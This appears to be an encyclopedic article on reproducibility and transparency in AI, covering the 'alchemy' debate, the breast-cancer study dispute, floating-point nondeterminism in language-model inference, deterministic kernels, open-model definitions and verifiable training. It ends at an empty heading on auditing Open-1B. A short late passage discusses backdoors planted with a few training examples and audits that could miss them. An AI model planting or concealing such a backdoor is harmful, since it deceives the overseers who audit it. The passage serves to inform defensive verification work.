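# Reproducible, transparent and well-understood AI systems, and when their unexpected effects can be anticipated

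## What is being asked for, and why some researchers object

In most sciences, researchers treat a result as established once others can inspect the work behind it, repeat it, and explain the result. Some researchers want to hold artificial intelligence to the same standard. They ask that AI systems and the findings about them be reproducible, so that others can get the same result. They ask developers to be transparent, disclosing how they built, tested and used a system in enough detail for others to check. They also want someone to understand the system well enough to explain its behavior and, ideally, predict it.

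The demand most affects large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because companies develop the most capable ones mostly in private. Critics of the demand argue that engineers have usually built useful machines before anyone could explain them, and that full disclosure can expose private data and trade secrets.

### How developers make a model

A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight, and the weights determine what the model computes. Nobody writes down the rules that the model follows. A training run is the whole computation that turns data, code and starting values into finished weights.

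At each step of the run, the training program measures how wrong the model's output is and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic rule in one line:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the error, and ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest. Developers have to choose the learning rate, η, which sets the size of each step. Such settings are called hyperparameters, and much of the argument about reproducibility is over whether people publish them.

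Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and updates to the model make high-scoring behavior more likely.

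The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has published unusually full figures for one such effort. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining the institute's 32-billion-weight model on 5.5 trillion tokens, with two short follow-up stages, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialized chips. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine more days. At $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $2.75 million, excluding the research that produced the training method. The largest developers pretrain their models for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts.

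Olmo 3 is a fully open model. Its makers released the weights, training data, code and recipe, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Most developers release less. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but its developer may keep the data and training code secret. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a company's service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and test most of the advanced models, and it accepts that companies sometimes need to withhold details to protect trade secrets.

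### Three demands that come apart

It is easy to assume that openness, repeatability and understanding arrive together. They often don't.

Researchers can reproduce some effects without agreeing on their cause. For example, in reinforcement learning for mathematics, a scoring program normally rewards correct answers, but when several groups assigned the rewards at random, some models still got better at mathematics. The research survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model, by 21.4 points on a standard test, compared with 29.1 points for rewards given for correct answers.

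The survey sets out three rival explanations for why random rewards can raise a model's test scores. The first is that clipping, which limits how far a single update can move the model, may strengthen habits the model already has. The second is that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for a comparable Llama model. The third is that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes for random rewards to reinforce.

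Later experiments have narrowed the possible explanations but not settled on one. On freshly generated arithmetic that Qwen could not have memorized, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports steady improvement from correct rewards and only marginal, unstable gains from random ones, which favors the memorization account. But in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did find gains from random rewards on synthetic problems, using Olmo 3's fully open predecessor. They trained two checkpoints of that model on the same responses with the same random rewards. In the best of sixteen runs for each, the later checkpoint rose from 13.5 percent to 80 percent, while the earlier one finished at only 9.5 percent. The average gains were far smaller, at 4.5 and 0.6 points respectively. Because the responses and rewards were identical, something in the starting weights must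 account for the difference, but it has not been identified.

Thorough documentation does not guarantee that anyone can repeat the work exactly. Olmo 3 is one of the best-documented language models, but *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of what models inherit from earlier ones, notes that somebody later changed the dataset published for reproducing the smaller Olmo 3 model, replacing some redacted documents with the word "[REMOVED]". A person who reruns the recipe with today's files is therefore training on different text, though the change may well make no practical difference. Bitwise reproducibility (getting the same result to the last bit on different hardware) is a separate problem that remains even when the text is the same.

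A company's explanation of its model's behavior can also be convincing even though no outsider can verify it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Much later, staff noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". They traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage that personality, which scored answers mentioning the creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited. The habit then spread to responses where nobody had selected the personality.

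This is a good investigation, and users could see the goblins for themselves. But only OpenAI has the reward, the training data and the intermediate checkpoints, so nobody else can rerun the experiment with the reward removed.

### The argument, premise by premise

Advocates of the three demands rarely write their case out in full. Put together from its parts, it runs roughly as follows.

1. A claim counts as scientific knowledge only if people other than its authors can check it.
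2. Outsiders cannot check many important claims about AI systems, because the developers withhold what a check would need.
3. Those claims are therefore not yet scientific knowledge, even if they happen to be true.
4. People can plan for a risk only if they know what causes it.
5. Nobody knows the causes of much of what AI systems do.
6. So nobody can plan properly for the risks that this behavior brings.

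Making a system reproducible and transparent is independent of understanding it. Someone could publish every file and still have no idea why the model behaves as it does.

The first premise depends on what "check" means. If it means rebuilding the system from scratch, very little modern AI can be checked, and the same is true of a good deal of expensive physics. If it means testing the finished product on new cases, even a closed model can be checked. For example, a hospital can run a cancer detector on its own scans without seeing the code. This test shows whether the detector works on those scans, but little about why it works or where it will stop working.

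The fourth premise is too strong. People manage plenty of hazards whose causes they don't know by watching for harm and reacting. OpenAI restrained GPT-5.5's goblin habit in its coding tool by adding an instruction to the prompt, which required knowing only the symptom. But the habit had come back in this new model because training started before anyone found the cause. A weaker premise still holds, that a developer who doesn't know the cause can respond to a problem it has seen but has little basis for predicting where the next one will appear. Simon and colleagues similarly argue that a technology is hard to regulate when nobody can describe it clearly.

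Two public disputes largely shaped the current case, one over the second half of the argument and the other over the first.

### Alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. He said in his speech that "machine learning has become alchemy", according to the technology news site Synced (2017). He complained that the field had accumulated tricks that worked well but that hardly anyone could explain.

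Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, replied within days. His *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* called the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. LeCun argued that useful devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. In his view, theorists do not take up a complicated phenomenon until it has practical importance.

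LeCun also thought the complaint dangerous, and here the argument was historical. Neural networks came with no mathematical guarantee that training would succeed, and by LeCun's account the field dropped them for more than ten years on that ground, although they worked. Researchers turned to methods they could prove things about, which LeCun compared to searching for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. (Among the methods LeCun mocked were "random feature methods", the subject of the prize-winning paper.)

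Neither Rahimi nor Recht asked the field to invent less, so part of this objection does not apply to them. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems, small building blocks that would let newcomers learn what a few gifted practitioners know by feel. He said that the problem was not a lack of theory and that "math for math's sake won't help". In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) used experimental physics as the model, asking researchers to run controlled experiments until they understood a puzzling result and to accept "because it worked" as a justification only as a last resort.

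Both sides made concessions. LeCun agreed that the field needs a better understanding of its methods but objected to the scolding. Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important and solve immediate problems. Recht admitted that one of the talk's examples of unstable training was an ordinary software bug that rounded a setting of 0.999 to 1 and caused divisions by zero. Two other examples remained valid, and in those, adding up the same numbers in a different order could lead training to a very different result.

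Recht also regretted that Rahimi had accidentally left out a line praising batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network, for working "amazingly well in practice". Batch normalization became a standard example in such criticism. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) note that its inventors credited its success to a reduction in something they never defined precisely, and that later papers repeated this explanation as established fact. They also cite work showing that a series of published improvements that researchers had credited to new designs came from better-tuned hyperparameters. Lipton and Steinhardt say that their own papers have some of these faults, and that standards of reproducibility had risen a great deal over the previous decade. This fits the distinction Hutson (2018) drew in *Has Artificial Intelligence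 Become Alchemy?* between the alchemy problem and researchers' failure to replicate one another's results.

The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* sensibly argues that LeCun is right if the aim is to find the lost keys, but that starting where the light is good makes sense if the aim is to learn the terrain.

The argument continues. Kolter (2024) gave a keynote titled *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy* at a workshop on the science of neural networks. Two years later, Simon and colleagues believe that a real theory is emerging, but they still write that developers train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They use LeCun's examples, the steam engine and the airplane, to make the opposite case, pointing out that the theory did come and that the theory of flight led to better aircraft.

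They also attribute the difficulty to complexity, since an experimenter can record every weight and update, and nothing about the learning process is hidden. That is true for people who have the files, but much is also hidden from anyone studying a closed model from outside.

### The breast-cancer study

The second dispute was about that. On January 1, 2020, *Nature* published a study by Scott Mayer McKinney and colleagues, most prominently at Google Health, of a system that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* (2020) reported that they tested the system on data that included almost 26,000 women at three British hospital groups, and found that it reduced missed cancers and false alarms.

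That October, *Nature* published *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, in which Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected that nobody else could repeat the work, though they did not dispute the system's promise. Google had not released its code, on the ground that it depended too heavily on internal tools and hardware. The written description was meant to make up for this, but it was incomplete. The system combined three networks, and for two of them the paper did not give the learning rate or the length of training. For one it did not name the method for updating the weights. They argued that even a complete description would be a poor substitute for code, because small details of code can change results markedly. They concluded that the omissions turned a scientific publication into "a promotion of a closed technology".

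McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020), all Google employees, answered each request. They wrote that any researcher could apply for access to the British images, the study's largest source of data, and that another group had already published results using them. The American images belonged to a hospital system, so Google had no right to share them. They said most of the code built on tools Google had already made public, and the rest ran Google's computer clusters and had "scant scientific value".

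They were more guarded about releasing the trained model. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, people could misuse an unregulated copy, and it is still unresolved who would be liable for any harm. An attacker might also be able to recover facts about the patients from the model's weights. They added that developing medical technology has to remain a sustainable business.

The concessions matter more here than in the alchemy dispute because they are specific. McKinney and colleagues acknowledged omitting some hyperparameters and published them in an addendum. Haibe-Kains and colleagues accepted that the law restricts the sharing of patient data and that McKinney and colleagues had been candid about the study's licenses. They said that where full release is impossible, a team could publish the model's predictions beside the correct labels, or let a few trained, independent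 investigators examine the data. They did not accept privacy as a reason to withhold code.

The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow and concerns whether the unreleased code matters to the science. The addendum supports the critics here, since it showed that a description its authors had thought sufficient lacked settings needed to rebuild the system. The concern that the weights could leak patients' data is harder to dismiss. The critics proposed differential privacy, a family of techniques for limiting what a model reveals about any one person in its data. The Google team replied that researchers were still working out how to protect vulnerable models.

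Google's system has since had a much larger test, which measured its results rather than examining how it was trained. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in 2026, covers version 1.2 of the system and 115,973 British mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The system flagged 54.1 percent of the cancers, against 43.7 percent for the first human reader, and correctly cleared 94.3 percent of the women without cancer, against 95.2 percent for the reader. A hospital deciding whether to use the system would probably find these figures more useful than the missing learning rates.

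This does not settle the matter in Google's favor, for two reasons. The company's researchers took part in the evaluation, and Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes it as the company's own work, so it is not the independent check the critics wanted. And when the team ran the system live at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they found a distribution shift, meaning that the cases differed from those the system had been tested on. They had to recalibrate the score at which the system flags a scan.

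## Why the same model gives different outputs, and how to make it repeat exactly

Critics of the breast-cancer study wanted files that Google had withheld, but having the files does not guarantee the same result. A language model will often give two different answers to the same question, even when its weights are unchanged. Some of this variation is deliberate, and the rest comes from how computers round numbers. Engineers now know how to remove the variation caused by rounding, though doing so has drawbacks.

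### Deliberate randomness

At each position in its answer, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", where the model might put "eggs" at 50 percent and "butter" at 49.9 percent. Normally the software draws at random in those proportions, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so it should write "eggs" every time.

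Computers produce random-looking numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Fixing the seed should therefore make the random draws repeatable. In practice, neither fixing the seed nor setting the temperature to zero is enough to make a model's output repeat exactly.

### Rounding

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits for each number, in a format called floating point. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He, explains the consequence with an imaginary computer that keeps three digits. Adding 1230 and 23.4 should give 1253.4, but the computer has to store 1250, and the lost digits never come back. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. On a real computer:

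(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so in the first line the 0.1 is lost to rounding when the computer adds it to the huge number, and the subtraction gives zero. In the second line the huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Exact arithmetic is associative, meaning that (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), but floating-point arithmetic is not. When He shuffled eight numbers whose true sum is zero and added them up 10,000 times, the program produced 102 different totals.

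Language models usually run in a less precise format than this. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) note that BF16 stores 1.00012 as exactly 1.

A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order rounds them the same way every time, so rounding alone can't explain the different outputs, and something must also be changing the order.

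### From a busy server to a different answer

Language models run on GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations at once on many cores. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the order in which these cores finish is not what makes a model's answers vary. This contradicts a popular explanation, roughly the one Yuan and colleagues give, that answers vary because many cores each compute part of a sum and the parts are added in whatever order the cores finish. The lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a GPU a thousand times and got identical bits every time. The programs that compute a model's answer hardly ever produce results that depend on finishing order.

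What changes the order is other people's requests:

1. A server handles many users at once. To keep the GPU busy, it processes whatever requests are waiting together, in a batch, so the size of the batch rises and falls with the load.
2. The GPU divides up its work differently for different batch sizes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a chip that has two cores and must add a, b, c and d. If that is the only sum, the cores split it and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four such sums, each core takes whole ones and computes ((a + b) + c) + d.
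3. The two orders round differently, so the scores for the next token differ slightly.
4. Usually the same token still wins. But if two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can swap them. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75 percent to 43.91 in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64.
5. Each token depends on the text before it, so one changed word can send the rest of the answer somewhere else.

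Anyone who could see the whole batch could predict the result exactly, but a user sees only their own request, so the output looks random to them.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. It asked the model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Those 8 account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have diverged later into at least 72.

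With software modified to always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers matched. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, says this test was run on Qwen3-8B, but Thinking Machines Lab used that model, which is much smaller, only to measure speed.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports the same pattern in tests of Qwen3-8B on SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Over 50 trials, one set of prompts produced as many as 18 distinct outputs in normal operation, but only one when the order was fixed.

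Customers of a closed model can't control the batch their request joins, and the company may change the model without telling them. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI lets customers set a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" results.

### How far scores can move

A different word in a biography of Feynman hardly matters, but a different test score might. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. The worst case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups.

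The standard deviation of 9.15 points measures how far the twelve results typically fall from their average. For it to be that large, the best and worst results must be at least 17 points apart. People often quote the figure as a variation of "up to 9 percent", which makes it sound like the gap between the best and worst results.

It is also an extreme case. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The two models that don't write out long reasoning stayed below 2 points even on AIME. Much of the text changed without affecting the score. In BF16, more than 90 percent of the 7B model's responses to the 500 problems differed somewhere between set-ups.

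A gain of a few points from one run on 30 problems may therefore be due to rounding error. Averaging over more runs reduces this variation. When Yuan and colleagues used random sampling, the 7B model's standard deviation across set-ups on AIME fell from 1.72 points with 16 runs per set-up to 0.37 with 64.

### Fixing the order of addition

The most direct remedy is to make the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, batch-invariant. A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. It is slower because it has to divide up the work in the same way for one request as for a hundred, and the best method for one works poorly for a hundred.

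Zhao and colleagues avoid most of the rewriting because most standard kernels give a request the same result anywhere in a batch, provided the batch keeps the same shape. Their system processes each prompt on its own, then pads the batch with dummy entries to a constant size while the model generates answers. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch without changing the arithmetic.

Like batch size, the number of GPUs can alter the order of additions, because large models are often split across several GPUs that each compute part of a sum. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran Qwen3-8B on AIME problems under twelve combinations of batch size and GPU count. Standard software gave twelve different outputs per problem. Batch-invariant kernels cut that to an average of 7.87. All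 twelve outputs agreed only when the team also imposed the same branching pattern of additions within each GPU and between GPUs.

Another approach is to round more finely without changing the order. With FP32, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME did not vary across the twelve set-ups, but FP32 doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 only for the calculation, which uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32. Finer rounding makes swapped tokens rare but does not eliminate them. Even in full FP32, 2.2 percent of the answers to the 500 problems differed between set-ups.

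### Repeating a training run

Training adds a second source of variation, because here the order in which cores finish does affect the result. After the model makes its predictions, the program works backward through the network to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a widely used program for this step lets hundreds of groups of threads add their contributions as soon as they finish. A deterministic mode makes them add their contributions in a fixed order, which leaves parts of the chip idle. *DASH* reschedules the work so that fewer groups have to wait, making the deterministic mode up to 1.28 times as fast.

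Determinism means getting the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. The Chinese company DeepSeek built it into the whole process for its largest models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company replaced NVIDIA's standard matrix-multiplication library with its own, and gave each part of the chip a separate place to collect its contributions before adding them in a fixed order. The company says it did this because engineers have a much better chance of finding out why the error suddenly jumped during a run if they can replay the run exactly.

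Rounding differences can also disrupt reinforcement learning, because developers usually generate the model's answers with one program and update its weights with another. The two programs round differently, so the updating program computes slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, as though another model had written the answers. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training when nobody corrected for the mismatch. Training went smoothly with either an ordinary statistical correction or programs that matched bit for bit.

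Using matched programs may still be better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics and reached 73 percent accuracy with matched programs, compared with 60 percent using standard software. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* gives open-source instructions for a matched run, and LMSYS reports two reinforcement learning runs with identical curves.

### Getting the same bits on different machines

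All of this can work perfectly on one type of chip and still not give bitwise reproducibility, which has to hold across different kinds of hardware. In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe what prevents it and how they dealt with each obstacle to train a model whose training steps outsiders can check on their own machines. The first obstacle is again the order of addition, so they use one fixed order everywhere. Three other obstacles are unrelated to the order.

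Many chips can compute a × b + c as one operation, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds once at the end. Others multiply, round, add, and round again. Suppose the three-digit computer from earlier computes 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The exact product is 1.5129. A chip that rounds it to 1.51 before subtracting gets 0, while a chip that rounds only at the end gets 0.0029. The software that translates a program for each chip often decides which method to use. Donaghy and colleagues turn off fused multiply-add everywhere.

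Chips also differ in how they handle subnormal numbers, which are so close to zero that the format can store them only with reduced precision. Apple's GPUs treat them as zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. The solution is to make every machine match the less precise behavior and treat them as zero.

The last obstacle is random numbers. Each manufacturer supplies its own generator, so the same seed produces different sequences on an Apple chip and an NVIDIA chip. On NVIDIA chips, the numbers can also depend on how the work was divided. Donaghy and colleagues calculate each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. The thousandth number is then the same on any machine, whether or not that machine has computed the 999 before it.

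Software updates can undo these precautions. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new driver can change the results of an unchanged program, and that the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training models, covers only runs on the same release and platform. NVIDIA does not fully disclose the order in which its matrix library adds numbers, so Yang and colleagues worked it out from experiments. They then built a substitute that matched the library bit for bit on three recent chips, except where they had found a bug in the library.

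### What exact repetition costs

The published figures for the cost range from almost nothing to a factor of five or more, largely because they measure different things.

| Source | What the figure measures | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Time to answer 1,000 short requests, Qwen3-8B on one GPU | 42 seconds instead of 26 (61.5% longer) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Speed of matrix multiplication alone | About 20% lower |
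| LMSYS | Time to complete 256 longer requests, average of six tests on Qwen3-8B | 34.35% longer |
| Zhao and colleagues | Text served per second with batch-invariant kernels, much larger models | Up to 74% lower |
| Zhang and colleagues | Response time when the GPU count may also vary | 22–63% longer |
| *BlockLock* | Response time with a fixed batch shape, batches of four | 5.4–6.9% longer |
| Qiang and colleagues | Speed of one step in training, before their improvement | Up to 37.9% lower |
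| Donaghy and colleagues | Speed of pretraining with the same bits on any supported hardware | About 5 times slower |

Some of the fall from 61 percent to 34 in the early figures was rapid progress, but the two teams tested different workloads. Hatta calls the 61.5 percent a drop in throughput, the amount of work done per second, but it is the increase in running time. Taking 42 seconds instead of 26 lowers throughput by 38 percent.

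The factor of five comes from comparing Donaghy and colleagues' system, which calculates largely with 8-bit whole numbers, with an ordinary 16-bit one. When both systems used 16 bits, theirs was 12.2 times slower on a single eight-GPU machine.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports "minimal performance overhead" for deterministic kernels throughout training and use. DeepSeek gives no overall percentage, but says that its matrix multiplication matches or beats the standard method in most major scenarios. If that is right, much of the slowdown elsewhere comes from kernels that nobody has optimized yet. LMSYS gives the same explanation for its own slowdown. Few teams can write their own matrix library, though, and the advice for the rest is more cautious. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, the manual for the open-source training tool verl, says throughput typically falls by 10 to 30 percent and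 recommends the setting only for debugging, testing and research.

### Does a single repeatable answer hide how a model behaves?

Joshi and colleagues think that making a model repeat its output exactly is the wrong goal. They argue that a language model defines a range of possible answers with a probability for each, and that forcing it to give one answer per question throws the rest away. A model may look safe because its most probable answer is harmless, even though one sample in a hundred is dangerous. They also report that methods which sample several lines of reasoning and compare the results work much worse when every sample has to be the same. They think the distribution of answers should be stable, along with the general meaning of what the model writes.

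This is a strong objection to testing a model once at temperature zero. As an objection to deterministic computation it mostly misses, because fixing the arithmetic does not require anyone to turn off sampling. LMSYS added a method that does both. For each possible token i, with probability p, the software computes

log p(i) + g(i)

and picks the token with the highest total. The g values are random-looking numbers that it calculates from the seed, following a distribution (the Gumbel distribution) chosen so that each token still wins with exactly its own probability. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* accordingly tells users to supply different seeds when they want varied answers and to reuse a seed when they want a particular answer again. A researcher can run a thousand seeds, report the full spread, and publish the list so that others with the same set-up can regenerate every answer.

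Variation from rounding is also not a good substitute for sampling. The differences among the 80 biographies of Feynman reflect how busy a server was as well as the probabilities the model assigned. Yuan and colleagues warn that researchers who mix the two can overestimate how uncertain a model is. They advise sampling many times and reporting the average with error bars, or using FP32 if only a single run at temperature zero is possible. Joshi and colleagues want something similar, but they accept that exact repetition is extremely valuable for debugging and for some scientific audits.

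A tester looking for rare failures might want both varied outputs and exact repetition. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a hundred samples, it takes about 300 independent samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that answer at least once. A recorded seed and a fixed order of addition then let the developer reproduce the answer and look for its cause.

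## Rebuilding a model from published ingredients and checking how it was trained

Engineers can repeat a computation exactly, but only if they have everything that went into it, and outsiders seldom have that for a language model. Hatta lists seven things that jointly determine how a model behaves: the training code, the data, the hyperparameters, the random draws during training, the software, the hardware and the weights. The weights are the product of the other six. Whether outsiders can rebuild a model or check how it was trained depends on which of the seven the developer withholds.

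| Missing | What an outsider can still do | What the outsider cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Use the model through a company's service, or train a new one from the recipe | Run the original privately, or compare a rebuilt model with it |
| Training data | Run the model and fine-tune it | Search the data for test questions, private text or planted examples |
| Training code | Write a substitute from the published description | Know which details the description left out |
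| Hyperparameters | Look for workable settings by trial and error | Rebuild the model closely without an expensive search |
| Random draws | Train a model that performs about as well | Start from the same weights and process the text in the same order |
| Software versions and hardware | Train a very similar model | Be sure of matching the original to the last bit |

Training data is usually the hardest missing ingredient to replace. A competent team can write its own training code and find reasonable settings, but nobody can work out from a model's weights everything it was trained on.

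### Two definitions of openness

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit behind the standard definition of open-source software, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. According to Hatta, it requires developers to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system. They can describe the training data instead of releasing it, provided that a "skilled person" could use the description to build a substantially equivalent system from the same or similar data.

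The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework lists 17 components of a model's development and grades releases by completeness into three classes, rising from Open Model to Open Tooling to Open Science. Open Science requires developers to release the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and log files. A developer who describes the data well but doesn't share it could therefore satisfy the Open Source AI Definition without qualifying for Open Science.

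The Initiative settled for a description of the data because the law often prevents developers from sharing the data itself. A collection of web pages may contain personal information or copyrighted work, and a legal exception that lets a developer copy pages for analysis may not cover sharing the copies. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends free software, objects that the definition doesn't require anyone to make the scientific process reproducible, since a similar dataset is not the original. Some members of Debian, a volunteer project that distributes free software, think their own rules would exclude most models that meet the definition.

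Who is right depends on what the data is for. People who want to adapt a model usually fine-tune it, which takes the weights and some new examples, so a description of the original data is often enough. That description is much less useful to someone checking the model for tampering. Donaghy and colleagues point to evidence that a few examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input. A description of trillions of tokens can be accurate and still omit those examples.

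The most popular open releases fail even the more lenient test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable ones and found that none came with the data recipe that the Initiative asks for. (This requirement comes from the Initiative's AI definition. Mozilla prints the older software definition beside the finding, and none of its ten points mentions training data.) Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, describes openness as a spectrum and gives the example of Nvidia's Nemotron models, for which the company has released much but not all of the data.

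### What fully open models include

A small group of mostly nonprofit and public developers releases nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has done so for several generations of models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists the weights, the full training data, code, recipes, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Ai2's latest release is a set of five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. In *Introducing Olmicro*, Ai2 promises the data, the code and 1,707 checkpoints for these models. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one eight-GPU machine, and training the largest takes about a week on sixteen such machines. A university laboratory could afford to rebuild at least the smallest.

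Apertus, from a group of Swiss universities and a national supercomputing center, is much larger. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 GPUs. They publish the code, checkpoints and tests, along with scripts for rebuilding the training data from public sources. They used only openly available data and left out pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, applying opt-outs as of January 2025 even to copies collected years earlier. Version 1.5 is now out, and the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site describes the data, code, weights and methods as "all documented and reproducible".

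The Marin project publishes its work while it is still in progress. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) introduces Snowball, a 67-billion-weight model trained on 10 trillion tokens. After pretraining, the team made more than 100 fine-tuned or otherwise adjusted versions and recorded the data, code and reasoning behind each. The released model comes from a chain of 14 of these versions, made using four techniques, one of which merges the weights of separate models. Someone with only the pretraining recipe could not reproduce the released model. By the team's own tests, Snowball is 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

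A model can be called "fully open" before all its files are published. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* announces a European model as "fully open, end to end", including its training data, but notes in a footnote that the data for the annealing phase, the last part of pretraining, is still being prepared and will follow soon. Until that data is released, outsiders can repeat most of the run but not the part that produced the final weights.

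### Why training the model again does not settle the matter

Someone who follows a fully open recipe exactly may still end up with slightly different weights. Either rounding differences or a few hundred documents that the developer used but never published could explain this, and the person has no way to tell which did.

Earlier methods tried to work around this. In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints and a record of the data used between them, and a verifier reruns some of the training between checkpoints. Because of rounding, the verifier has to accept any result close enough to the saved one, and a dishonest developer may be able to hide a change inside that margin. In proof-of-training-data, from Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, the verifier looks for statistical traces of the data, such as a model's tendency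 to predict text unusually well just after training on it. Donaghy and colleagues object that both methods give only a probable answer and could miss a backdoor that took very few examples to plant.

The alternative is to eliminate the margin and require the verifier's result to match exactly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) did this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* for two small networks, with 23 million and 117 million weights, on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Their trainer calculates at higher precision than the final result requires, rounds, and records which way it rounded values near a rounding boundary so that the verifier can round them the same way.

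### How an audit of Open-1B works

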